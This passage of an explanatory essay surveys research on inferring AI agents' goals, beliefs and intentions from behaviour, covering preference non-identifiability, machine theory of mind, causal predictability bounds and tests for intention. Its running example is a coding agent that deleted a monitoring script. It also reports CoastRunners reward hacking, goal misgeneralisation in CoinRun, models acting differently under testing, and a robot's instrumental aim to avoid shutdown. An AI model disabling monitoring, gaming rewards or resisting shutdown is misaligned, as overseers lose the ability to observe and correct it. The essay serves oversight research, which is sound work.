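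2. Three degenerate pairs, listed below, require only a few lines of code beyond the policy. They must be among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Any pair that fits has a mirror image, with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the mirror image also fits, and it is about as simple as the original.
4. A pair that people would accept as a true account of a human being's goals and biases is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones.

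The degenerate pairs would give the following accounts of the coding agent that deleted the monitoring script:

- **Indifferent planner, no goals:** the agent values nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward function.
- **Greedy planner, goals copied from the behaviour:** the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It deleted the script because it wanted to delete the script at that moment.
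- **Anti-greedy planner, the same goals reversed:** the agent loses a point whenever it does what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second and third steps hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is shortest, but only by building the answer into it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step without proving it. A true account of a person has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree across cultures about which choices are rational, and they sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements, so the policy alone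 doesn't determine which choices reflect a person's goals and which are mistakes.

Even if the fourth step is wrong and the true pair is the simplest of all, its mirror image, with exactly the opposite goals, is almost as simple. Simplicity therefore isn't enough to identify the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that measures counting a program's running time don't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, with one pair covering some situations and another covering the rest.

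An observer can still predict the agent, because all the pairs that fit make the same predictions as long as the planner and the goals stay the same. Their predictions differ when either one changes. For example, if a software update stops the coding agent from misreading commands, it will keep deleting the files if it wanted to delete them, but will stop if it was trying to archive them. The difference also matters for deciding what to fix and whom to blame.

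### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People still manage to judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely, or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. People cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. Examples are "people rarely want to lose money" and "nobody makes the same simple mistake a thousand times". Each assumption rules out some of the explanations that fit the behaviour, and the behaviour can then help to choose among the rest.

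Lewis's constraints on interpretation work in the same way. His rationalization principle excludes the anti-greedy account, in which the agent has no good reason for anything it does. It doesn't exclude the greedy account, since an agent that wants to do exactly what it does acts perfectly rationally. The principle of charity counts against the greedy account, because we would not have wanted such a thing in the agent's place. Lewis's doubt that two very different interpretations could fit perfectly may therefore be reasonable for people, if charity is allowed, but it is less obvious what "we would have wanted" in an AI system's place.

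Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which the agent is rational and only her goal and belief are in doubt. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and believes from the odds that she will win. She may also call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes from his manner that he has the tens.

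If Alice were a program, reading her code might show which beliefs and goals led to her choice. A program that calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her would look like a money maximiser, provided its variables represent what their names suggest. Another good test would be to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, though an observer who infers her goal from this is still assuming that she isn't making a mistake.

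One response is to learn the biases from data. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising 2019 attempt to learn a whole planner, which starts close to noisily rational and then adapts to an agent's systematic errors. Researchers can train such a planner on tasks where they know the goal, then use it on tasks where they don't. This works well if the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both. That is a normative assumption, but a modest one, and it is often more believable than assuming that all mistakes are random.

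Developers of an AI system also know what they trained it to do. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted to win the race would think it hopeless at racing, but one who knew that training had rewarded the score would see that it was very good at getting points.

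Knowing the training objective makes the degenerate and mirror-image accounts much less plausible, since a training process that rewards points is unlikely to produce an agent that hates points and keeps getting them by accident. Developers can also measure a model's competence directly. If a coding agent uses the delete command correctly in 99% of unrelated tasks, someone who says it deleted the script by mistake has to explain what was different this time.

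The training objective narrows the model's goal to a set of plausible ones but doesn't identify which one the model ended up with. Højmark and colleagues pointed out that wanting the grader's approval and wanting what the developers wanted can produce the same behaviour in training, so further experiments have to distinguish between such goals. Some of the agent's beliefs can also stay hidden, even if it is rational and its goal is known.

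### Networks that infer mental states

Another approach is to let a neural network learn how to interpret agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, an early example, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simple agents moving around small grids, without programming in a theory of how the agents made decisions. One part of ToMnet summarised what an agent had done in past episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.

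ToMnet learned to predict how an agent would act on a false belief. In one test, an agent saw the object it wanted but had to visit another square before going back for it, and the objects sometimes swapped places in the meantime. The agent could see only a five-by-five window of squares, whereas ToMnet was given the whole grid. When a swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head for the object's old position. It did so even when its training included no swaps, though it somewhat overestimated how much a distant swap would affect the agent.

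This success in prediction did not require ToMnet to separate beliefs from goals. To get ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on examples labelled with the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. The agents produced these reports as an extra output that did not affect their actions. The researchers doubted that the method would scale, partly because observers outside the laboratory rarely have such access to others' beliefs. ToMnet also could not infer the preferences of agents that were unable to see the objects, because their behaviour did not reveal which object they preferred.

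In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) address the same problem with a network that has separate outputs for desires and beliefs. They simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that a few of the places were closed. The network was given some of a pedestrian's earlier walks and the beginning of the current one. It then estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and predicted the destination from these estimates and the path so far.

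The simulator supplied every pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs as training labels. Halfway through a walk, the network's first guess at the destination was right 36% of the time, both for pedestrians it had trained on and for new ones, compared with about 4% for random guessing. A standard inverse planning method that was given the pedestrians' way of choosing routes was right 35% of the time for the familiar pedestrians and 40% for the new ones. When the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs absent from training, the network was right 34% of the time at the halfway point. A similar network that trained on the same labels, but didn't have to base its prediction on the estimated beliefs and desires, was right 28% of the time.

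The network recovered desires much better than beliefs. It correctly classified whether pedestrians believed a place was open or closed 76% of the time, but they believed most places were open. For places they wrongly believed were closed, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 33%. Removing the belief output changed its prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point.

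Doering and colleagues also edited the network's estimates. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with a liking for one kind of place raised the predicted chance of going to such a place by about 34 percentage points on average. Marking the intended destination as closed lowered the predicted chance of going there by only about 2 points. When they made the same edits to the simulated pedestrians, the network's top prediction matched where the pedestrian went in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and how common false beliefs were.

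These results show that a network can learn to separate desires from beliefs when it is trained with the correct labels. They don't show that behaviour alone determines the separation, and Doering and colleagues don't claim that it does. They state that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and that without true labels nobody could distinguish a network that infers beliefs from one that detects something that merely correlates with them.

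The simulator also provided the normative assumptions. Its pedestrians take nearly the shortest route to their destination, and their preferences never change. If one of them stops visiting a favourite café, they probably think it has closed, and the network uses this kind of contrast between long-term habits and recent walks to infer beliefs. A real person might have stopped going because they no longer like coffee.

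For real data, Doering and colleagues suggest looking for events that should change beliefs but not desires. If a commuter changes route only after the operator announces that a line is closed, the commuter has probably learned about the closure and still wants to reach the same destination. With an AI agent, engineers can make such an announcement themselves instead of waiting for one.

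## A medical system facing a new kind of patient

An observer may know an agent's goal, and know that the agent never errs in pursuing it, yet still be unable to predict what the agent will do when its surroundings change. Bellot and colleagues worked out how far an observer can narrow down what the agent might do. Their running example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and is then used for patients who also take a second drug.

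### Assumptions

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The observer can see the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. In the medical example, it is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it. If treatment 1 cures 60% of patients there, a grounded agent believes that it does. The assumption is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and error in that setting, as long as it sometimes tried each treatment on each sort of patient. Finally, they assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the true rates rather than estimates from a sample.

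Few real agents meet all these conditions, and when an agent's rationality is unknown, its behaviour reveals even less about its beliefs. But if the observer can't predict an agent even under these favourable conditions, the only remaining reason is its hidden world model.

### Two world models that fit the same data

Patients in the example have a blood pressure of either 0 or 1. They come in five equally common types, which stand for hidden differences such as fitness and attitudes to health. In the table, a 1 in a treatment column means patients of that type recover. The last four columns show what two world models, A and B, predict for patients after a drug has set their blood pressure to 1.

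| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | A, with drug: treatment 0 | A, with drug: treatment 1 | B, with drug: treatment 0 | B, with drug: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

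Neither the agent nor the observer can see a patient's type. They see only that 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, that treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half, and that each treatment cures a third of the other patients. Both world models imply exactly these figures, so a grounded agent could have either model.

Now suppose the system moves to a clinic where everyone takes the drug. An agent with model A expects treatment 1 to cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 to cure 20%, so it gives treatment 1. An agent with model B expects treatment 1 to cure 40% and treatment 0 to cure 80%, so it gives treatment 0.

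The models match on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but differ on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with that blood pressure. These patients may not respond to the drug as the others do, because the hidden traits that gave them a different blood pressure may also affect their response. More records from the old clinic would only repeat the same figures. The causal hierarchy theorem is the general result that data collected without an intervention almost never determine what the intervention would do.

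### The preference gap

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in their expected utilities in the new setting, according to the agent's world model. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in model A and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in model B. The agent gives treatment 1 if the gap is positive.

The observer doesn't know the gap but can work out how low it could be:

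- Treatment 1 cures all of the 40% of patients who already had a blood pressure of 1, and the drug changes nothing for them. At worst it cures nobody else, so its success rate is at least 0.4.
- Treatment 0 fails for half of those same patients, or 20% of the total. At best it cures everyone else, so its success rate is at most 0.8.

The gap is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in model B. Treatment 0 cures at least 20% of patients and treatment 1 might cure all of them, so the reverse gap, treatment 0's cure rate minus treatment 1's, is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without any data, both lower limits would be −1. The records narrow the range, but either treatment could still have the higher cure rate.

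For any two decisions d and d*, the same count gives:

lowest gap for d over d* = P<sub>d</sub>(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P<sub>d*</sub>(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1

Here Z is blood pressure, Y is recovery, and the subscript shows which treatment the patients received. If the result is positive, every world model that fits the data favours d over d*, so the observer can rule out d*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two are equivalent. With many options, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision. The full theorem also covers agents that see other facts about a patient, and allows the drug to change those facts.

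With other data, we could have predicted the agent's choice. Suppose that 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 without the drug. Of all patients, 85% have this blood pressure and recover with treatment 1, while 60% have it and don't recover with treatment 0. The lowest possible gap is then 0.85 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.45, so every grounded agent will choose treatment 1.

The formula is positive only if the two joint probabilities add up to more than 1. Neither can exceed the share of patients who started with a blood pressure of 1, so that share has to be more than half. In the original example it was 40%, so the observer couldn't have ruled out either treatment even if one had cured all of these patients and the other none.

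### Known and unknown changes

An observer can tighten the limits by watching an agent in several settings where it is grounded. Suppose new patients will take the blood-pressure drug and follow a diet that holds their blood sugar at a set level. If the agent has already treated patients on the drug, only the diet is new. If 90% of those patients already had the blood sugar that the diet produces, only the responses of the other 10% are unknown. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such settings never loosens the limits, and that the observer can use whichever setting gives the best figure for each treatment.

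At the other extreme, the agent may learn that something about blood pressure has changed without learning what. The gap could then be anywhere between −1 and 1, and no amount of data would let the observer narrow that range. For example, the agent might believe that every patient's blood pressure has flipped, and that at the new level treatment 1 never works and treatment 0 always does. The old records can't rule this out because they show each patient only at their old blood pressure.

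In practice, people usually know something about the new patients. Suppose the system moves to an older population in which 90% have a blood pressure of 1. The agent and observer both know this figure, but not what caused the change. The 10% without a blood pressure of 1 might all be people whom treatment 1 would have cured at that level, which would cut its guaranteed successes from 40% to 30% of the population. Treatment 0 could still succeed for 80%. Among patients with a blood pressure of 1, the lowest possible value for treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's is therefore (0.3 − 0.8) / 0.9, or about −0.56.

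For treatment 0 over treatment 1, the theorem gives a limit of −1, which rules nothing out. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't always give the best possible limit, and a direct count does slightly better here. Treatment 0 is guaranteed to succeed in at least 10% of the population and treatment 1 can succeed in at most 90%, so the gap is at least (0.1 − 0.9) / 0.9, or about −0.89.

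### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also consider approximately grounded agents, such as one whose beliefs can put up to a tenth of the probability in the wrong place. They sampled random beliefs within this margin and found lowest gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, instead of −0.4 and −0.8. Random sampling can miss the worst case, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. The first gap drops by 0.2 because both joint probabilities in the formula can fall by 0.1. The second drops by only 0.1 because one of the joint probabilities is already zero.

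An agent may also fail to notice small differences between treatments. If it reliably avoids the worse treatment only when the gap exceeds a threshold λ, the observer can predict its choice only if the lowest gap is above λ, not just above zero. The more favourable data gave a lowest gap of 0.45, so the observer can still predict an agent with a threshold of 0.3 but not one with a threshold of 0.5.

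The observer's task is harder when the agent may be pursuing a proxy goal, its own idea of a patient's progress, instead of the recovery that doctors record. If the two could be completely unrelated, the observer can't rule out anything. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when a patient recovers, the agent also counts the case as a success at least 90% of the time. The lowest gaps are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

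However, this assumption alone could never rule out a treatment, because it puts no limit on how often the agent counts a failure as a success. The lower bound on the gap between the treatments' scores is then a product of two probabilities minus 1, which can't be positive. If we also assume that the agent counts a failure as a success at most 10% of the time, the favourable data become useful again. Treatment 1 scores at least 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 by the agent's measure, and treatment 0 at most 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.46, so the gap is at least 0.305. An observer who suspects that the agent is pursuing a proxy therefore needs evidence about both kinds of mismatch.

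Knowledge of causes can help more than extra data. Suppose everyone, including the agent, knew that no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients on the drug would then respond like those who already had a blood pressure of 1, of whom treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half. The gap between the two cure rates would be exactly 0.5, so the agent would give treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits still tighten under a weaker version of this assumption, which applies only among patients who share some recorded trait.

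### How well the assumptions fit language models

Grounding is probably the most doubtful assumption for a language model. A model that learned about medicine mainly from text has not seen what happens to the patients it treats, so its beliefs may not match the hospital's figures. The assumption that its utility is known is also doubtful, because the training objective doesn't identify a model's goal. Bellot and colleagues add that developers may train a system never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. Their causal models also exclude feedback, in which an effect influences its own cause, but an agent that treats a patient over several weeks will adjust each treatment to the results of the last.

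The assumption that a model's choices follow from one consistent set of beliefs has better support. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each language model 16 questions about every case. Some questions required a probability and others a decision, with the stakes expressed in different ways. For example, a rule to act whenever the probability is above a third should lead to the same decision as an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

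Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers took cases from an area they had not used to fit their method, or expressed the stakes in a way they had not used to fit it. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

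So the best models act much as if they had a single belief about each case. This doesn't make them grounded, because consistent beliefs can be wrong. The experiment also measured beliefs about whether something was true, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, whereas an agent's choices in a new setting depend on what it thinks would happen if someone changed the causes. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' beliefs change noticeably as they reason, so a belief inferred from one session may not hold in another.

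Tests create a further problem if a model reacts to signs that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the results of a finite set of tests may then fit several underlying dispositions that lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Whether the agent is being tested corresponds to blood pressure in the medical example. If all the old records come from tests, nobody has seen the agent's decisions or their results outside a test, and the lowest gap is −1.

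### Beliefs about unfairness and harm

A world model also implies beliefs about what would have happened to the same patient in other circumstances. Some definitions of fairness and harm depend on such counterfactuals.

On one such definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. To measure perceived unfairness, Bellot and colleagues take the average result the agent believes members of one group would have had as members of the other, and subtract the average result they did have. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of women. The agent could believe that it would have cured none of these women, or all of them, if they had been men, so the difference can lie anywhere between −0.7 and 0.3.

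The range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair. The range is also always exactly 1 wide, so behaviour can't show that the agent believes its decisions are close to fair. Bellot and colleagues describe an agent that perceives no difference as one that "intends" to be fair, but perceiving no difference is a belief about effects, which the agent could hold without caring about fairness.

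They also consider direct discrimination, which compares the groups while keeping everything else about the person the same. They show that behaviour limits this measure only weakly, because the range their formulas give always includes zero and is at least 1 wide.

Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm. On the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a treatment harms a patient if the patient doesn't recover but would have recovered with the alternative. In the old clinic, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, and a grounded agent believes these figures. The agent's beliefs about harm must then fall within these limits:

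- **Treatment 1:** it fails for 40% of patients, so it can't harm more than 40%. It might cure everyone whom treatment 0 would cure, and then it harms nobody. The believed chance of harm is between 0 and 0.4.
- **Treatment 0:** it fails for 60% of patients, so it can't harm more than 60%. Treatment 1 cures 20 percentage points more patients, so at least 20% must do worse with treatment 0. The believed chance of harm is between 0.2 and 0.6.

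If the chosen treatment has success rate s and the alternative has success rate a, the believed chance of harm lies between max(0, a − s) and min(a, 1 − s).

The preprint and Bellot and colleagues' conference paper both print a different formula, with limits of max(0, s + a − 1) and min(s, a), which seem to be limits on the chance that both treatments would succeed. If both treatments cured everyone, the printed formula would put the chance of harm at 100%, even though nobody would be worse off. The proof correctly expresses harm as the chance that the alternative succeeds and the chosen treatment fails, so the mistake appears to come in the last step.

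An observer can use the blood pressure records to narrow the limits, since the treatments don't affect blood pressure in this example. Among patients with a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 cures everyone and harms nobody, while treatment 0 harms half. Each treatment cures a third of the remaining patients, so neither can harm more than a third of them. Over all patients, the chance of harm is therefore between 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 for treatment 0. A grounded agent that gave everyone treatment 0, perhaps while still trying out both, would have to believe that at least a fifth of its patients would have done better with treatment 1, which could matter to a court deciding what the agent knew.

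### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

Other results look much more encouraging. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. They also proved that an observer can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so making good decisions requires knowing how that treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

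The observer's method is to mix different changes and find the point at which the agent switches decision. In the medical example, suppose the observer tells the agent that a share p of patients take the drug, but not which ones. Treatment 1 is ahead by 0.2 among patients who don't take it. According to model B, treatment 0 is ahead by 0.4 among those who do. An agent with model B is indifferent when:

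0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.4 × p, so p = 1/3.

If the agent switches to treatment 0 once more than a third of patients take the drug, the observer can calculate that its preference gap for patients on the drug is −0.4. An agent with model A never switches, because it believes the drug increases treatment 1's advantage. To measure that agent's gap, the observer would have to mix in another change that makes the agent prefer treatment 0, such as a drug that sets blood pressure to 0.

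Richens and Everitt show that an observer who does this for every variable can recover the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility, except in some finely balanced cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes. The theorem applies to decisions that don't change the surroundings before the result, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others.

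In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals while keeping its environment fixed. They assume that the agent can carry out instructions with up to n steps, and that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The observer offers the agent two incompatible goals, and its choice is evidence of which is easier to achieve. For example, if pressing a button opens a valve with some unknown probability, the observer could let the agent choose between making the valve open at most 60 times in 100 presses and making it open more than 60 times, then repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 60. The agent's choice will switch when that number, divided by 100, is near the true probability.

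If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 for instructions of 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about the probabilities, because Richens and colleagues can construct one that makes the best choice whatever they are. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The theorem requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this condition.

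The method recovers facts about the environment that a competent agent must have learned, which may differ from the world model it uses to make decisions. To recover the agent's own world model, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well by the standards of that model, even if the model is wrong. The same method then returns the agent's beliefs, with the same accuracy. Either way, the agent has to be competent over the relevant goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where it isn't, an observer can construct a different world model under which the same behaviour looks competent.

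These results are consistent with those of Bellot and colleagues because the two observers have different evidence. The observer in the medical example watches the agent in one clinic and has to predict its choices in another. Richens and Everitt's observer knows how the agent would choose under every change, including the one in question. That observer's evidence therefore already covers the drug, including the agent's switch to a different treatment when a third of patients take it.

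Watching the agent pursue many goals in the old clinic wouldn't settle the question either. It would show what the agent believes its treatments do there, which the grounding assumption already covers. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For instance, an agent can plan well using the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

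An agent's good record in the old clinic doesn't show that it will choose well in the new one. In Bellot and colleagues' example, model A is the true one. An agent with model B would correctly prefer treatment 1 in the old clinic, but in the new clinic it would give a treatment that cures 20% of patients instead of one that cures 80%. The observer therefore can't reliably predict the agent's choice by testing both treatments on patients who take the drug and assuming the agent will choose the better one.

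## Testing for intention by granting the outcome in advance

An investigator of the deleted script has to find out what the agent wanted from the deletion, whereas the observer in the medical example knew what the agent wanted and tried to work out what it believed. Ward and colleagues propose testing for intention by supposing that an outcome had been certain whatever the agent did. If some other action would then have been just as good for the agent, it intended the outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

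### Bob's fire and a robot that fetches coffee

In the arson case, suppose the insurance money is worth 50 to Bob and the garage 30, and he doesn't care about Alice's car. Lighting the fire leaves him 20 better off than doing nothing. The test gives these results:

- **The insurance money:** if the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50. Bob intended to get the money.
- **The burnt garage:** if the garage were going to burn down anyway, the insurer would pay and Bob would be 20 better off without lighting anything. That is just as good as lighting the fire, so he intended the garage to burn.
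- **The burnt car:** if the car were going to burn anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0. Bob did not intend to destroy it.

The test therefore also counts the means to a goal as intended. For example, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If the beans were already in the machine, the robot could skip that step and still deliver the coffee, so it intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intends to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it that goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals.

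### Several reasons at once

The simple test can fail when an agent has more than one reason. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were certain to look generous whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth 4 and donating would still be worth 7, so she would still donate. The same is true of the other two benefits, so the simple test implies that she intended none of them.

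Ward and colleagues therefore let the observer guarantee several outcomes together. With any two of the benefits guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 8, which is better than donating. But the observer could add anything to such a set, including the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't care about. So the set must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it is enough to make keeping the money better. This rules out the newsletter, because the two benefits are enough without it. Each benefit belongs to a minimal pair, so Alice intended all three.

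The definition treats chance the same way. Suppose an algorithm picks addictive videos to keep a user watching, but the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The algorithm can't affect whether the user falls asleep, so guaranteeing the watching time on those nights makes no difference, and the minimal set leaves those nights out. The algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where its choice of video affects whether they do.

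In symbols, let π be the policy the agent followed, π̂ an alternative, and U the agent's utility. Let Y be a set of outcomes and W the circumstances in which the observer guarantees them. The agent intended the outcomes in Y, in those circumstances, if

E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[U<sub>Y,W</sub>]

and nothing can be removed from Y or W without making this false. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative if, in circumstances W, the outcomes in Y turned out as they would have under π. The agent's own world model supplies the probabilities. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intends an outcome it believes it can't affect.

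### Which alternative, and which variables

The result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, illustrate this with a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, or no job at all. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

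Instead of deleting the script, the coding agent could have left it running or paused it until the task was finished. If pausing would have saved as much time as deleting, wanting to finish sooner might explain why the agent didn't leave the script running, but not why it chose to delete it rather than pause it.

Ward and colleagues took the idea of minimal sets from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition has two steps. An agent intends to affect a variable if another action would be just as good once the agent's effect on that variable, perhaps along with its effects on others, was guaranteed. It intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if it thinks the value is possible and no other possible value would be better for it. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but the only outcome the surgeon intends is survival,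 even if the patient dies.

Ward and colleagues object to the second step. If a sleeping user gives the video algorithm its highest possible score, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch by falling asleep, even though it can't influence whether the user falls asleep. The definition also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend ordinary watching, even though that was why it chose the addictive videos. Ward and colleagues avoid both results by asking which particular outcomes were the agent's reason for acting.

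Both definitions can also miss an intended outcome when another intended outcome leads to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades and the job they lead to. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too and wouldn't need to study, so the grades alone form a minimal set. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study to get the grades. Their definition therefore implies that she didn't intend to get the job, although it provides half of the benefit. Ward and colleagues' rule about minimal sets gives the same result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can correct this by adding a separate variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, but an observer has to know to add one.

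The choice of variables can also decide whether someone intended a death. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop where it hits a man, whose body stops it. If the collision and the man's death are separate variables, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision was needed to stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the person intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the person can't imagine one event without the other. Similarly, an observer of the coding agent has to decide whether "the script stops" and "reviewers can't see the agent" are one event or two.

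### Replacing beliefs with behaviour

An observer usually can't see an agent's utilities or world model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If Γ(M) is the policy the agent adopts in environment M, the agent behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed in W),

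where Y and W are again minimal.

The behavioural and subjective definitions always agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a best policy however the observer changes the environment, and it must prefer the alternative unless its usual policy is strictly better.

Bob's case shows why. Suppose he stays at home once the insurance money is certain. Lighting the fire would still be worth 20, so if he is optimal, staying at home must now be worth at least as much, which is the subjective test. Conversely, suppose staying at home would be at least as good as lighting the fire once the money is certain. An optimal Bob then stays at home if that is better, and the second condition makes him stay if the two are equally good.

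When the agent is not optimal, the test can miss a real intention or find one that isn't there. If the insurer promises to pay anyway but Bob never opens the letter, he will light the fire, and an observer will wrongly conclude that he didn't want the money. Similarly, a person who waters plants out of habit may carry on after the plants' growth is guaranteed. A system whose answers vary with small changes in wording may change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to the outcome, and an observer will then wrongly conclude that it intended that outcome.

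Ward and colleagues argue that the test is useful for GPT-4 because its adaptability brings it close enough to robustly optimal. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities when pursuing a goal and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The theorem is therefore only a rough guide to such models, and an observer has to look for other explanations of each change in behaviour.

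### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

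Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running to the right even when the coin was directly in front of it. Placing the coin there made it easy to get but did not guarantee that the agent would get it. The test is still good, since an agent that wanted the coin would have picked it up. They did not check every set of outcomes that included the coin, which would have been impractical. They conclude only that getting the coin wasn't enough reason on its own for running to the end.

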